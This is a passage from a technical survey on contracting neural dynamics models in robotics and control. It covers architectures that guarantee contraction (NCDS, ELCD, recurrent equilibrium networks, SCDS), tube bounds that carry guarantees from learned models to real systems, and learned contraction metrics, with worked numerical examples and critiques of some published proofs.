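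With 100 demonstrations per task, the method averaged 69 per cent success on the four simulated tasks, against 44 per cent for the best alternative. When Lee and colleagues removed the dynamics model, success fell from 89 to 74 per cent on PickCube, from 56 to 22 per cent on DrawTriangle, and from 32 to 15 per cent on StackCube. On a real arm, with only ten trials for each of three tasks, the method succeeded in 67 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for a standard diffusion policy.

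A further experiment on PickCube tested the contraction more directly by adding noise to the predicted future at the start of refinement. The success rate stayed between 88 and 93 per cent at every noise level, and the final predicted image was about as accurate as without noise. A version that used the same networks but never updated the predicted future did not recover. Two baselines that also fixed their prediction in advance did worse as the noise increased, but without noise they succeeded about as often as the full method. On this task, then, the repeated correction helped only when the initial prediction was poor.

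## Can contraction be built into the network?

The penalties in the previous section apply only at recorded states, and training may fail to meet the condition even there. Another approach is to choose an architecture that contracts for any weights. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the weights without constraints, and the network contracts even if training stops early or fits the data badly.

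### Capping each layer

A feedforward network alternates matrix multiplications with a fixed activation function such as tanh. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's spectral norm, and tanh never stretches them, because its slope lies between 0 and 1. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Spectral normalisation, which dates from 2018 work on image generators, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. For two layers with norms 2 and 3, this lowers the bound on the network's constant from 6 to 1.

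Multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by 0.9 caps its Lipschitz constant at 0.9. Such a model is a contraction, so its rollout error never exceeds ten times its largest one-step error. Engineers estimate the spectral norm of each weight matrix by power iteration, which can slightly underestimate it, so a normalised layer may still stretch distances a little.

This cap applies to Euclidean distance, which seriously restricts what the network can represent. The matrix from the first section with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) eventually shrinks every state to zero, but its spectral norm is 2.12, so no network with a constant below 1 can represent it. Dividing the matrix by 2.12 would change its long-run decay from a factor of 0.5 per step to 0.24. Many models predict the change in the state, g(x), so that the next state is x + g(x). Capping the constant of g at 1 still allows the sum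 a constant of up to 2. For continuous-time models, as the first section showed, a Lipschitz constant does not determine whether trajectories converge. A cap is still useful for limiting how sharply a network can vary between data points, and the Neural Lander, a drone-landing controller in the next section, uses it for this purpose.

*Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control* (2026) normalises its layers but obtains contraction in another way. Its activation function, GELU, has a slope of up to about 1.13, so normalising the layers would not guarantee a constant of 1 anyway. The paper's model predicts disturbances with a latent state, and the matrix that multiplies this state has the form

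A = −(β + μ)I − LLᵀ + K

where β is a fixed positive number and neural networks compute μ ≥ 0, L and K from the input features. K is skew-symmetric, meaning that Kᵀ = −K, so δᵀKδ is zero for every displacement δ. The other terms give δᵀAδ ≤ −β‖δ‖², so the latent state contracts at rate β or faster, whatever the networks output. The next two architectures use almost the same matrix, but let it depend on the state itself, which complicates the proof.

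### Starting from the Jacobian

Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (NCDS), model a robot's motion as ẋ = f(x), where x is the robot's position and f gives the velocity it should have there. Instead of f, their network outputs a square matrix N(x), from which they form

Ĵ(x) = −(N(x)ᵀN(x) + εI)

For any displacement δ, δᵀĴδ equals −‖Nδ‖² − ε‖δ‖², which is at most −ε‖δ‖². If Ĵ is the Jacobian of f, the system contracts in Euclidean distance at a rate of at least ε for every setting of the weights.

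To recover f, the method integrates Ĵ along the straight line from a reference point x₀ to x:

f(x) = v₀ + ∫₀¹ Ĵ(x₀ + s(x − x₀)) (x − x₀) ds

where v₀ is a learned velocity at x₀. In one dimension this is ordinary integration. If N(x) = x, ε = 0.1 and both x₀ and v₀ are zero, then f(x) = −x³/3 − 0.1x. Its slope is −x² − 0.1, exactly the value of Ĵ.

In two or more dimensions there is a gap in the argument. The integral has Ĵ as its Jacobian only if each row of Ĵ is the gradient of some function, and nothing in the architecture enforces this. Suppose Ĵ is diagonal with entries −(1 + 3x₂²) and −1, and x₀ and v₀ are zero. The integral gives

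ẋ₁ = −x₁(1 + x₂²) and ẋ₂ = −x₂

At the point (2, 1), the true Jacobian of this system has rows (−2, −4) and (0, −1), and the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is +0.56. Two trajectories near that point can therefore move apart at first, even though every matrix the network outputs is negative definite.

A weaker guarantee still holds, because the average of negative definite matrices along the line is also negative definite. If v₀ is zero, the distance to x₀ shrinks at rate ε or faster. Otherwise, trajectories end up within ‖v₀‖/ε of x₀.

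Adding a constraint that makes Ĵ a true Jacobian would close the gap, but it would also limit the systems the network can represent. Ĵ is symmetric, and Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* that a system with a symmetric negative definite Jacobian always moves straight down the slope of some bowl-shaped function. Such a system cannot oscillate, so the network could not represent the damped spring from the section on contraction.

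The experimental results for NCDS are stronger than the proof. On two-dimensional handwriting motions, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues started five trajectories at random nearby points and tracked the average distance between them. The distance fell steadily under NCDS but not under the other methods they plotted. This is good evidence that the trained system contracted near those motions, but it does not cover other states or other weights.

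### What the integral costs, and the latent space

Computing each velocity requires the network's matrix at many points along the line, and the number of entries in the matrix is the square of the state's dimension. One step took 1.23 milliseconds for a two-dimensional state and 40.9 milliseconds for an eight-dimensional one. The method also needs a solver that adapts its step size, so the computing time varies between steps, which is awkward for real-time control.

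Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues therefore learn the motion in a lower-dimensional latent space. A decoder pads the latent vector with zeros to match the dimension of the robot's state, then applies a series of invertible layers. Since an invertible smooth change of coordinates preserves contraction, two trajectories that approach each other in the latent space also do so after decoding. The Gompertz growth law from the earlier section is a simple case. In the coordinate z = ln x it becomes ż = −z, which contracts in the ordinary distance, and the metric 1/x² is the same distance written in terms of x.

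With the latent space, a step in eight dimensions took 20.2 milliseconds. For a human tennis forehand, with 44 dimensions compressed to two, a step took 121 milliseconds, or about eight steps per second. But the decoded trajectories lie on a low-dimensional surface in the full state space. A robot that starts away from this surface must first move onto it, and this movement is not guaranteed to contract.

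The tests used dynamic time warping distance, which compares the shapes of two paths and ignores differences in timing. On two-dimensional handwriting, NCDS scored 1.37, worse than the 0.72 of the best alternative, Euclideanizing flow, which guarantees convergence to the target but not contraction. On four motions stacked into one eight-dimensional motion, NCDS scored 2.28 and the alternatives scored between 4.69 and 10.22. On the joint angles of a seven-jointed arm, NCDS scored 1.18 and the alternatives scored at least 2.63.

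A follow-up paper, *Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024), adds a skew-symmetric part to Ĵ and tests different ways of choosing ε. On a grid of states around the demonstrations, the slowest contraction rate was 0.010 with a constant ε and about 0.0001 with two of the newer variants. By the tube formula from the section on contraction, a constant disturbance d could then push the system up to 100d off its path in the first case and about 10,000d in the second. The architecture guarantees contraction, but the guaranteed rate may be too small to be useful in practice.

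### Multiplying instead of integrating

Jaffe and colleagues avoid the integral. Their model, Extended Linearized Contracting Dynamics (ELCD), starts from the fact that any smooth f with an equilibrium x* can be written as a matrix times the distance from x*:

f(x) = A(x)(x − x*), with A(x) = −P(x)ᵀP(x) + Q(x) − Q(x)ᵀ − αI

P and Q are neural networks, α is a positive constant, and x* can be fixed in advance or learned. Evaluating f takes one pass through each network and a matrix multiplication. Along a trajectory, half the squared distance to x* has derivative (x − x*)ᵀA(x − x*). The skew-symmetric part Q − Qᵀ cancels in this expression, and the rest is at most −α‖x − x*‖². The system is therefore stable, and every trajectory approaches x* at rate α or faster.

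As with NCDS, however, A(x) is not the Jacobian of f, because A itself changes with x. The section on contraction used the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂

to show that stability at a point is not enough. ELCD can represent it exactly, with x* = 0 and a matrix A with rows (−1, x₁) and (−x₁, −1), whose symmetric part is −I. As that section showed, no metric with finite bounds makes this system contract over the whole plane.

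Jaffe and colleagues use a converse theorem to show that a contraction metric exists on every compact set of states that contains x*, though the overshoot factor depends on the set and can be very large. They call the result global contraction. Every trajectory does converge to x*, but in general the gap between two trajectories need not contract under a single bounded metric.

The bound on the distance to x* also restricts what ELCD can represent, because it allows no overshoot. The linear system whose matrix has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1) is stable, but its state's distance from zero can grow by a factor of about 1.57 before it shrinks, so ELCD cannot represent it directly. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 changes the matrix to one with rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1). Its symmetric part has eigenvalues −0.5 and −1.5, so ELCD can represent the rescaled system with any α up to 0.5. In the original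 coordinates, the guarantee then has an overshoot factor of 4.

For nonlinear systems, Jaffe and colleagues learn the change of coordinates with an invertible network built from coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and transforms the others by an amount that depends only on the unchanged ones. A simple version is

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂e^(s(x₁)) + r(x₁))

where s and r can be any networks. Inverting it requires no inverse of s or r, because x₁ is still available to recompute them. Unlike the NCDS decoder, this network keeps the number of dimensions the same, so no states lie off the surface.

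Jaffe and colleagues train the coordinates and the dynamics together. NCDS trains its encoder first, with an objective that makes the latent data resemble a standard normal distribution but does not favour coordinates in which the motion contracts. They could not fit the data by training the encoder first, so they trained their version of NCDS jointly for the comparison.

ELCD had the lowest mean error on all eight datasets in its paper. On two-dimensional handwriting its error was 0.12, against 0.59 for NCDS, and on a two-link pendulum it was 0.03, against 1.35. The ELCD paper attributes the pendulum result to the skew-symmetric part, which allows oscillation. On a 16-dimensional pendulum, ELCD (0.44) and Euclideanizing flow (0.45) were nearly tied. NCDS did much worse relative to the other methods here than in its own paper. On eight-dimensional handwriting, for example, the ELCD paper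 reports errors of 5.04 for NCDS and 2.66 for Euclideanizing flow, while the NCDS paper reports 2.28 and 10.22. The methods were implemented and tuned separately for each paper, so these rankings depend considerably on who ran the comparison.

### Recurrent networks with a metric of their own

NCDS and ELCD describe motions that run without outside input. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (RENs), built a contracting model that accepts inputs such as actions or sensor readings. It has a hidden state z and a vector w of neuron outputs:

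zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ + b

wₜ = σ(Dwₜ + Czₜ + Euₜ + c)

where u is the input and σ is an activation function with slope between 0 and 1. Since w appears on both sides of the second equation, computing it means finding an equilibrium, hence the name. If D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and a single pass from the first to the last is enough. Ordinary multilayer networks are a special case.

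Let Δz, Δw and Δv be the differences in hidden states, neuron outputs and neuron inputs between two copies of the model that receive the same inputs. Because the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, Δw lies between 0 and Δv for each neuron, so Δw(Δv − Δw) is never negative. Revay and colleagues combine this with a matrix inequality on the weights to ensure that ΔzᵀPΔz falls at every step for some constant positive definite matrix P, which is a contraction metric.

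Checking such an inequality during training is expensive for large models. Instead, they start from a free matrix X, form H = XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for every X, and read the weights off the blocks of H in such a way that the inequality holds automatically. The simplest case has one hidden number, no neurons and the update zₜ₊₁ = azₜ. Here X is a 2 × 2 matrix and

a = H₂₁ / ((H₁₁ + H₂₂)/2)

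Because H is positive definite, |H₂₁| is less than √(H₁₁H₂₂), and a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so |a| is always below 1. For example, if X has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) and ε = 0.1, then H has rows (1.1, 2) and (2, 5.1), and a is 2/3.1, or about 0.65. Gradient descent can therefore change X in any direction, and the model will still be contracting.

RENs learn the metric P along with the weights, which removes the main restriction of spectral normalisation. They can represent every stable linear system, including the one whose matrix has norm 2.12.

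Solving for w one neuron at a time is slow on graphics processors, which are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove the matrix D and replace the layer of neurons with a deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This leaves a feedback loop between a linear system and the deep network. If the linear system's gain (the most it can amplify a signal) is below 1, differences shrink each time they go round the loop, and the whole model contracts. Spectral normalisation is one way to build the inner network, though the experiments used a different type of layer. The linear part accounts for the metric, so the Euclidean bound on the inner network restricts the model less than the same bound on a whole model would.

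| Task | REN, time per call | R2DN, time per call | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling vibrations of an F-16 | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 times |
| Estimating the state of a reaction-diffusion process | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 times |
| Feedback control of a linear system | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 46 times |
| Classifying images read pixel by pixel (CIFAR-10) | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 times |

Accuracy was similar overall. R2DN was slightly worse on the F-16 and CIFAR-10 tasks and better on the reaction-diffusion process.

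All these guarantees compare two runs with identical inputs. When a policy chooses inputs based on the state, runs that start from different states can receive different inputs. For example, the model xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + aₜ contracts for any fixed sequence of actions, but under the policy aₜ = xₜ the closed loop is xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ, which diverges. A contracting dynamics model therefore does not guarantee a stable closed loop unless the policy's sensitivity to the state is also limited.

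State estimation doesn't have this problem. An estimator receives the same measurements whatever its initial guess of the state, so contraction removes the effect of that guess. *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) uses continuous-time RENs for this purpose. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) replaces the update of a GRU, a standard recurrent network, with one that provably contracts. Along eight validation trajectories with 26,888 time steps, the measured contraction rate of the first layer averaged 2.18 and never fell below 2.16.

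Two other successors are more specialized. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) builds RENs whose inverses also contract, and *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (2026) proposes a contracting continuous-time model for time-varying inputs.

### A policy that plans contracting motions

Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, use a REN to imitate an expert. (Abyaneh also led the work on contractive diffusion policies in the previous section.) Their policy, SCDS, has three parts:

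z(0) = P⁺g⁻¹(y₀), ż = f(z), ŷ = g(Pz)

The first equation converts the robot's starting state y₀ into a latent state. The latent state evolves under f, a continuous-time REN that contracts at a chosen rate γ, and the last equation converts it into a planned robot state ŷ. P is a learned matrix, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the closest thing to an inverse when P may not be square), and g is a stack of coupling layers. Training runs the plan forward and compares it with the demonstrated states, so the method doesn't need the expert's velocities.

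The output layers leave the rate unchanged because they act separately at each moment. If two latent states are a distance d apart at time t, the planned states are at most Cd apart, where C does not depend on t. The bound on the distance between planned states therefore also decays as e^(−γt).

The overshoot constant does change, because the starting gap between robot states must also be converted into a latent gap. Suppose the REN has an overshoot constant of 1.5, P scales vectors by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and g scales distances by a factor between 0.5 and 3. Converting into the latent space can double the gap twice, once through g⁻¹ and once through P⁺, and converting back can multiply it by 2 through P and by 3 through g. The new constant is 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36, and the bound falls below the initial gap only after about 3.6/γ. In general, P contributes the ratio of its largest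 to its smallest nonzero stretch. (The formula printed in the paper mistakenly squares the smallest one.) For coupling layers, the stretch of g may be bounded only on a limited region, so the constant depends on where the robot can start.

Abyaneh and colleagues also bound the mean squared error for a robot that starts at a new state. With M demonstrations, a starting state whose distances to the M demonstrated starting states sum to at most R, an overshoot constant α and a long horizon scaled to length 1, the bound is approximately

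(error on the demonstrations) + α²R²(1 − e^(−2γ)) / (2γM)

The first term is a weighted average that gives most weight to nearby demonstrations. The second accounts for the gap between the new plan and the plans from the demonstrated starts, and it shrinks as γ grows. Their proof adds the two squared errors as if they were distances. If both gaps are 0.5 and point the same way, the square of the total gap is 1, but the sum of the two squares is 0.5. Doubling both terms makes the bound valid.

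The test used handwriting motions and recorded robot manipulation. In the manipulation data, the 14-dimensional state consisted of joint positions and velocities. New starting states lay within a ball around a demonstrated start, with a radius of 10 per cent of that start's distance from the origin. SNDS and SDS-EF (the Euclideanizing flow again) guarantee convergence to the target but not contraction. The table gives mean squared errors:

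| Method | Handwriting, demonstrated starts | Handwriting, new starts | Manipulation, demonstrated starts | Manipulation, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.04 | 8.63 | 1.75 | 44.98 |
| SNDS | 0.02 | 2.73 | 2.42 | 6.88 |
| SDS-EF | 0.03 | 1.78 | 3.30 | 11.10 |
| SCDS | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

When the methods start from demonstrated points, they differ little on handwriting, and behaviour cloning nearly matches SCDS on manipulation. The differences are large when they start from new points. The most informative comparison is with SNDS and SDS-EF, which both reach the target but deviate from the expert's path on the way. When Abyaneh and colleagues replaced the REN with an ordinary recurrent network, some trajectories diverged, which is further evidence that contraction explains the difference.

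The computed bounds were 0.49 for handwriting and 2.91 for manipulation, only slightly above the measured errors. But the estimate of α comes from random samples, which can miss the worst case, so the bounds would not be certified even with the missing factor of 2 included.

### From the plan to the robot

SCDS guarantees that planned motions converge. A separate low-level controller turns the plan into joint torques or velocity commands. If this controller keeps the robot within a distance δ of its plan, two runs end up at most 2δ apart, but nothing in the network limits δ. The plan depends only on the starting state and the elapsed time, so it doesn't change if someone pushes the arm halfway through. Only the low-level controller can correct for the push, unless the software computes a new plan from the new state. Abyaneh and colleagues ran the policies on a simulated arm and a simulated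 wheeled robot.

NCDS takes the robot's current state at every step and outputs a velocity, so a push affects the next command. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues pushed a real seven-joint arm while it was drawing, and it recovered and finished the motion. The method still relies on a controller that delivers the commanded velocity.

A contracting system that doesn't depend on time or outside inputs has only one equilibrium, so all its motions end in the same place. The manipulation demonstrations did not all end in the same state, and given several of them, SCDS converged to an average motion, which is a poor outcome if the object to be grasped was in a different place each time. The conditional version of NCDS in the follow-up by Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues takes an extra input, such as a camera image of the object, so each image gives a contracting system with its own endpoint. If the object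 moves during the grasp, the robot follows it with the lag described in the section on contraction.

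## When does a guarantee for the learned model hold for the real system?

The architectures of the previous section make a model contract for any weights, but training changes only the model, not the machine's own dynamics. An engineer may want the machine's trajectory to stay close to the one the model predicted, for example so that a drone does not hit a wall. A bound on the size of the model's error is enough for this. If the engineer wants the machine's own closed loop to contract, so that any two of its runs converge, they need a bound on how steeply the error changes with the state.

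### A tiny error with a steep slope

Suppose the learned closed loop is ẋ = −x, which contracts at rate 1, and the real one is

ẋ = −x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The model's error never exceeds 0.01, so by the tube formula from the section on contraction, a real trajectory that starts at the same point as the model's always stays within 0.01 of it, or one centimetre if x is in metres.

The slope of the error is 10 cos(1000x), which reaches 10, so near zero the slope of the real system is about +9. Two real trajectories that start at 0.0001 and −0.0001 settle near 0.0029 and −0.0029, almost 30 times as far apart as they began. The real system is not contracting, because it has seven equilibria within 0.01 of zero and a contracting system can have at most one.

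A real system can contract as fast as its learned model and still settle at a different point. For example, if the model is ẋ = −x and the real system is ẋ = −x + 5, the model error is constant, so its slope is zero and both systems contract at the same rate, but the real system settles at 5 instead of the predicted 0.

For a constant metric M, the effect of the slope is easy to compute. An error with Jacobian E adds 2δᵀMEδ to the rate of change of δᵀMδ. If the spectral norm of E never exceeds s, this term is at most 2s√(m̄/m̲) times δᵀMδ, so the real system contracts at a rate of at least

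α − s√(m̄/m̲)

With α = 1 and √(m̄/m̲) = 2, this rate is positive if the error's slope stays below 0.5. If M varies with the state, the size of the error matters too, because the error changes the real system's velocity and therefore Ṁ. An ordinary training loss measures only the size of the error at recorded states, so two networks with the same loss can have very different slopes between those states.

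### When the error grows away from the plan

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the tube result for learned models. They assume that the model and the real system run under the same controller, that the model contracts at rate α, and that its error is at most ε at every state the real system visits. The tube formula from the section on contraction then holds with ε as the disturbance. The real system does not have to contract, but it may leave the region where the engineers recorded their data, and the error bound has to hold there too.

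A model is usually most accurate near its data, so Tsukamoto and colleagues also allow an error that grows with distance from the plan. If it is at most ε₀ + ε₁ times the gap between the real trajectory and the planned one, a wider gap brings a larger error, which widens the gap further. The contraction rate falls to

α − ε₁√(m̄/m̲)

and the radius of the tube becomes ε₀√(m̄/m̲) divided by this reduced rate. For α = 1, √(m̄/m̲) = 2 and a constant error ε₀ = 0.05, the growth ε₁ has the following effect:

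| Error growth ε₁ | Reduced rate | Tube radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no bound |

An error whose slope never exceeds 0.2 meets the growth condition with ε₁ = 0.2. If the metric is constant, the real closed loop also contracts, at a rate of at least 0.6. The sine error meets the condition with ε₀ = 0.01 and ε₁ = 0, so the tube is narrow even though the real system does not contract.

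One way to keep the real system near its data is to collect the data after computing the tube. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe LAG-ROS, a method that samples states throughout the tube around each planned trajectory, so that the policy network trains on the deviations it is likely to encounter. A computationally intensive controller computes the right action at each sampled state, and the network learns to copy it. In a simulation of several small spacecraft moving in a plane, the tube's radius grew towards 0.125, and the planned paths stayed at least that far from obstacles.

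### Training a network to output the metric

These results need a metric M(x), which engineers can rarely write down by hand, so they train a network to produce one. M(x) must be positive definite at every state. If the network outputs a square matrix Θ(x) and M(x) = Θ(x)ᵀΘ(x) + wI for a fixed w > 0, then M(x) is positive definite for any network weights, and all its eigenvalues are at least w. If Θ(x) is triangular (a Cholesky factor), the network outputs n(n + 1)/2 numbers instead of n², which is 21 instead of 36 for a system with six state variables.

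A positive definite M is a contraction metric with rate α only if Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2αM has no positive eigenvalues. Training therefore computes this matrix at sampled states and penalises its largest eigenvalue if it is positive. For the damped spring from the section on contraction, with α = 0.25, the Euclidean metric gives eigenvalues of 0.5 and −1.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Raising the off-diagonal entries of M from 0 to 0.5 changes the eigenvalues to −0.25 and −0.75, so the penalty is zero.

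Tsukamoto and colleagues instead train their neural contraction metric on examples. Convex optimisation computes a good metric at each sampled state, and the network learns to reproduce it. The controller then evaluates the network once at each moment rather than solving an optimisation problem. Errors in the learned metric cause small errors in the control action, which the tube formula treats as another disturbance. Both methods check the inequality only at samples. Proving it for every state in between takes formal verification, which a later section covers.

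Training the model and the contraction metric together can satisfy the contraction penalty without giving a useful guarantee for the real system. In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) report that joint training generally ended with a valid metric for a highly inaccurate model. They therefore fit the model first, then froze it and trained the metric.

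One can also learn a metric from real trajectories without any model. Tsukamoto and colleagues' theorem for this case assumes that the real system contracts in some unknown metric. If the learned metric violates the contraction inequality for only a small share of starting states and directions, the real system also contracts in the learned metric, at a somewhat lower rate and outside an exceptional region. For several types of function, the share of violations falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trajectories. This is one of the few results about contraction of the real system itself, but its assumption is close to what an engineer would want to prove.

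### A policy and its metric from recorded data

In *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data*, Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues (2021) trained a policy and a metric together, using a model learned from recorded trajectories. They added a small random displacement to each recorded state, moved the original and displaced states one step forward through the model under the policy, and measured the distance between them in the learned metric before and after the step. The first loss term is the average change in this distance. Contraction alone does not determine where the trajectories converge, so a second term penalises the distance to the target after a fixed number of steps.

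They then show that the real closed loop also contracts if the model contracts with enough margin to absorb two effects of the model's error. The first grows with the error's Lipschitz constant multiplied by one plus the policy's Lipschitz constant, because a shift in the state also shifts the action. The second grows with the size of the error multiplied by how fast the metric varies. If the metric is constant, the second effect is zero and only the error's Lipschitz constant matters, as in the calculation above.

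Their definition of contraction averages over random displacements, which makes it weaker than the usual one. For example, a map that multiplies one coordinate by 1.2 and another by 0.5 shrinks a random displacement in the plane to about 0.89 of its length on average, so it meets their definition. But two states that differ only in the first coordinate still move 20% further apart at every step.

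The experiments, all in simulation, measured tracking error instead of this condition. Rezazadeh and colleagues trained five models of a drone with ten state variables, each less accurate than the one before, and tried to steer the drone from 256 starting states to a target. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error, with "failed" where training or planning produced no stabilising controller:

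| Model's test loss | With contraction loss | Without it | Planning with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000057 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| 0.000082 | 2.03 | 2.53 | 2.97 |
| 0.000114 | 2.21 | 3.32 | 6.46 |
| 0.000158 | 2.89 | 5.39 | failed |
| 0.000264 | 3.57 | failed | failed |

With the best model, the methods are within one standard deviation of each other. The advantage of the contraction loss appears as the model gets worse, as one would expect from a tube argument. In a test on a simulated double pendulum, the policy brought the learned pendulum to its target but the true pendulum came to rest slightly off it, which illustrates a tube in practice.

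### Estimating the error between data points

So far we have assumed the size of the model's error. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that if every state of interest lies within r of a training point, the error at those states is at most the largest training error plus r times the sum of the network's and the real system's Lipschitz constants. This sum can greatly overestimate how fast the error changes. If the real function is 3x and the model is 2.9x, the constants add up to 5.9, but the error changes by only 0.1 per unit of x.

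Chou and colleagues bound the learned model's error at a new state and action using L, the Lipschitz constant of the error. For each training point, they add the error there to L times its distance from the new point, and they use the smallest sum as the bound. With L = 0.03, a training point 0.5 away with an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.025.

They estimate L by sampling pairs of new points near the data, querying the true system at both, and computing how steeply the error changes between them. They keep only the largest slope from each batch of pairs. Extreme value theory shows that these maxima follow a Weibull distribution if the batches are large enough and the true maximum is finite. They fit this distribution, check the fit with a statistical test, and use its upper end plus a safety margin as the estimate of L. The car example took 5,000 new samples, and the quadrotor and rope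 examples took 10,000 each. Such samples are easy to collect in simulation, but on a physical drone each one would require bringing the drone to a chosen state.

Sampling can miss a steep error, such as the earlier 0.01 sin(1000x), when x is one of eight coordinates (six for the state, two for the action) that each range from −1 to 1. The errors at two points differ by at most 0.02, so the slope between two sampled points can reach 1 only if they lie within 0.02 of each other. Fewer than one random pair in a trillion is that close. The estimate of L would therefore be far too low, even though the fit could look excellent.

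### Planning inside the trusted region

The trusted region contains every state and action within a distance r of a training point. A larger r leaves more room for planning but raises L and may add states where the contraction condition fails. Chou and colleagues start with the smallest r that makes the region connected and increase it as long as the contraction condition holds and planning gets easier.

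The controllers use a control contraction metric, a metric in which some controller makes the system contract. In directions that the controls cannot influence, the system must contract without control. The planner builds a tree of possible trajectories by applying random actions for random lengths of time in the learned model. It computes the tube along each new branch and rejects the branch if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted region. Branches that stay near accurate data have thinner tubes and are rejected less often.

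Feedback affects the width of the tube in two ways. It pulls the machine back towards the plan, but it also changes the action, which takes the machine further from the recorded actions. If the correction is at most k times the tracking error, the reduced contraction rate is

α − L√(m̄/m̲)(1 + k)

The quadrotor example had α = 0.09, L = 0.007, √(m̄/m̲) ≈ 7.3 and k ≈ 1.96, which gives a reduced rate of about −0.06. Because this rate is negative, the tube can keep growing, and the guarantee covers only plans of limited length. The rope example had a positive reduced rate of about 0.02, but it used a trained policy with a fixed limit on its corrections. This limit alone would widen the tube to the largest allowed tracking error after about eleven seconds.

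The phrase "with a given probability" in the paper refers to the estimated constants, each of which has a 97.5 per cent chance of being on the safe side. There are five estimates (L, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M, k and the check that the contraction condition holds), and multiplying their probabilities gives about 88 per cent. This is the probability that the sampling produced valid constants, in which case every accepted plan is safe. Otherwise, none has a guarantee. The figure does not cover noise in the training data, which the method assumes away, or changes to the machine after the data collection.

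Chou and colleagues compared their planner with four simpler versions on a simulated car, a planar quadrotor and a rope with 22 state variables. The table shows how often the executed trajectory left its computed tube:

| Planner | Car, 50 trials | Quadrotor, 65 trials | Rope, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted region, error bound from L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted region, average training error | 6 | 14 | 10 |
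| Trusted region, largest training error | 0 (no plan in 19) | no plan in any | 6 |
| No region, largest training error | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| No region, error bound from L | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The first and last rows use the same formula, but in the last row the plan leaves the trusted region. L is an estimate for that region, and outside it the formula fails almost every time. The single error bound for the whole region, in the third row, is a poor substitute because it was too large for any quadrotor plan and still too small for most rope plans.

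### Tubes around Koopman models

Another recent method uses a Koopman model, which replaces the state with a longer list of functions of the state, chosen so that the list evolves almost linearly. For example, let x₁ become 0.9x₁ and x₂ become 0.5x₂ + x₁² at each step. The list (x₁, x₂, x₁²) then evolves exactly linearly, because x₁² becomes 0.81x₁². For most systems, no finite list evolves exactly linearly, so the model has an error. When there are control inputs, engineers often use a bilinear model, which also contains products of inputs and list entries.

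de Jong and Lazar (2026), in *Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics*, train a metric and a feedback controller for such models at sparsely sampled points. The controller plans ahead with the model, executes the first action and plans again, and it tightens the constraints so that the real system stays within limits even if it deviates from the plan. They prove that a feasible plan always leads to another at the next step, and that the real system ends up closer to its target the smaller the model's error is. Both results assume that the error belongs to a known bounded set. Estimating such a set is the problem that Chou and colleagues tried to solve with samples.

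Their condition tracks the squared distance E between the real trajectory and the plan, measured in the metric. At each step

E_next ≤ (1 − α)E + νw²

where w is the size of the model's error and ν a constant found along with the metric. From this they derive a long-run bound on the ordinary distance,

√(ν/m̲) · w / (1 − √(1 − α))

This formula is loose because the derivation takes the square root of each past error's contribution separately. For example, the map x → 0.85x with errors of at most 0.01 satisfies the condition with M = 1, α = 0.19 and ν = 10, and the formula gives a bound of 0.32. Solving the recursion for E and taking one square root at the end gives √(ν/(αm̲)) · w, or 0.073. The largest possible gap is 0.067. A planner that used the looser formula would keep more than four times as far from obstacles as necessary.

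### Landing a drone

*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) is an early application of these ideas to hardware. A drone close to the ground gets extra lift from its own airflow. Standard formulas describe this ground effect poorly for several rotors in motion. The researchers had a pilot fly a 1.47-kilogram drone at different heights for about six minutes. They subtracted gravity and the expected rotor thrust from the measured motion, and trained a network to predict the remaining force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. Spectral normalisation capped the network's Lipschitz constant.

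The controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it wants the rotors to produce. But the prediction depends on the motor commands the controller is trying to find, so the controller inserts the previous commands into the network and solves for new ones. For example, if the required thrust is 10 minus 0.2 times the thrust itself, iterating from 10 gives 8, 8.4 and 8.32, and approaches 8.33. With the drone's state held fixed, the iteration is a contraction if the network's Lipschitz constant is small enough relative to the strength of the motors. This contraction applies to the motor commands, and a separate argument covers the drone's motion.

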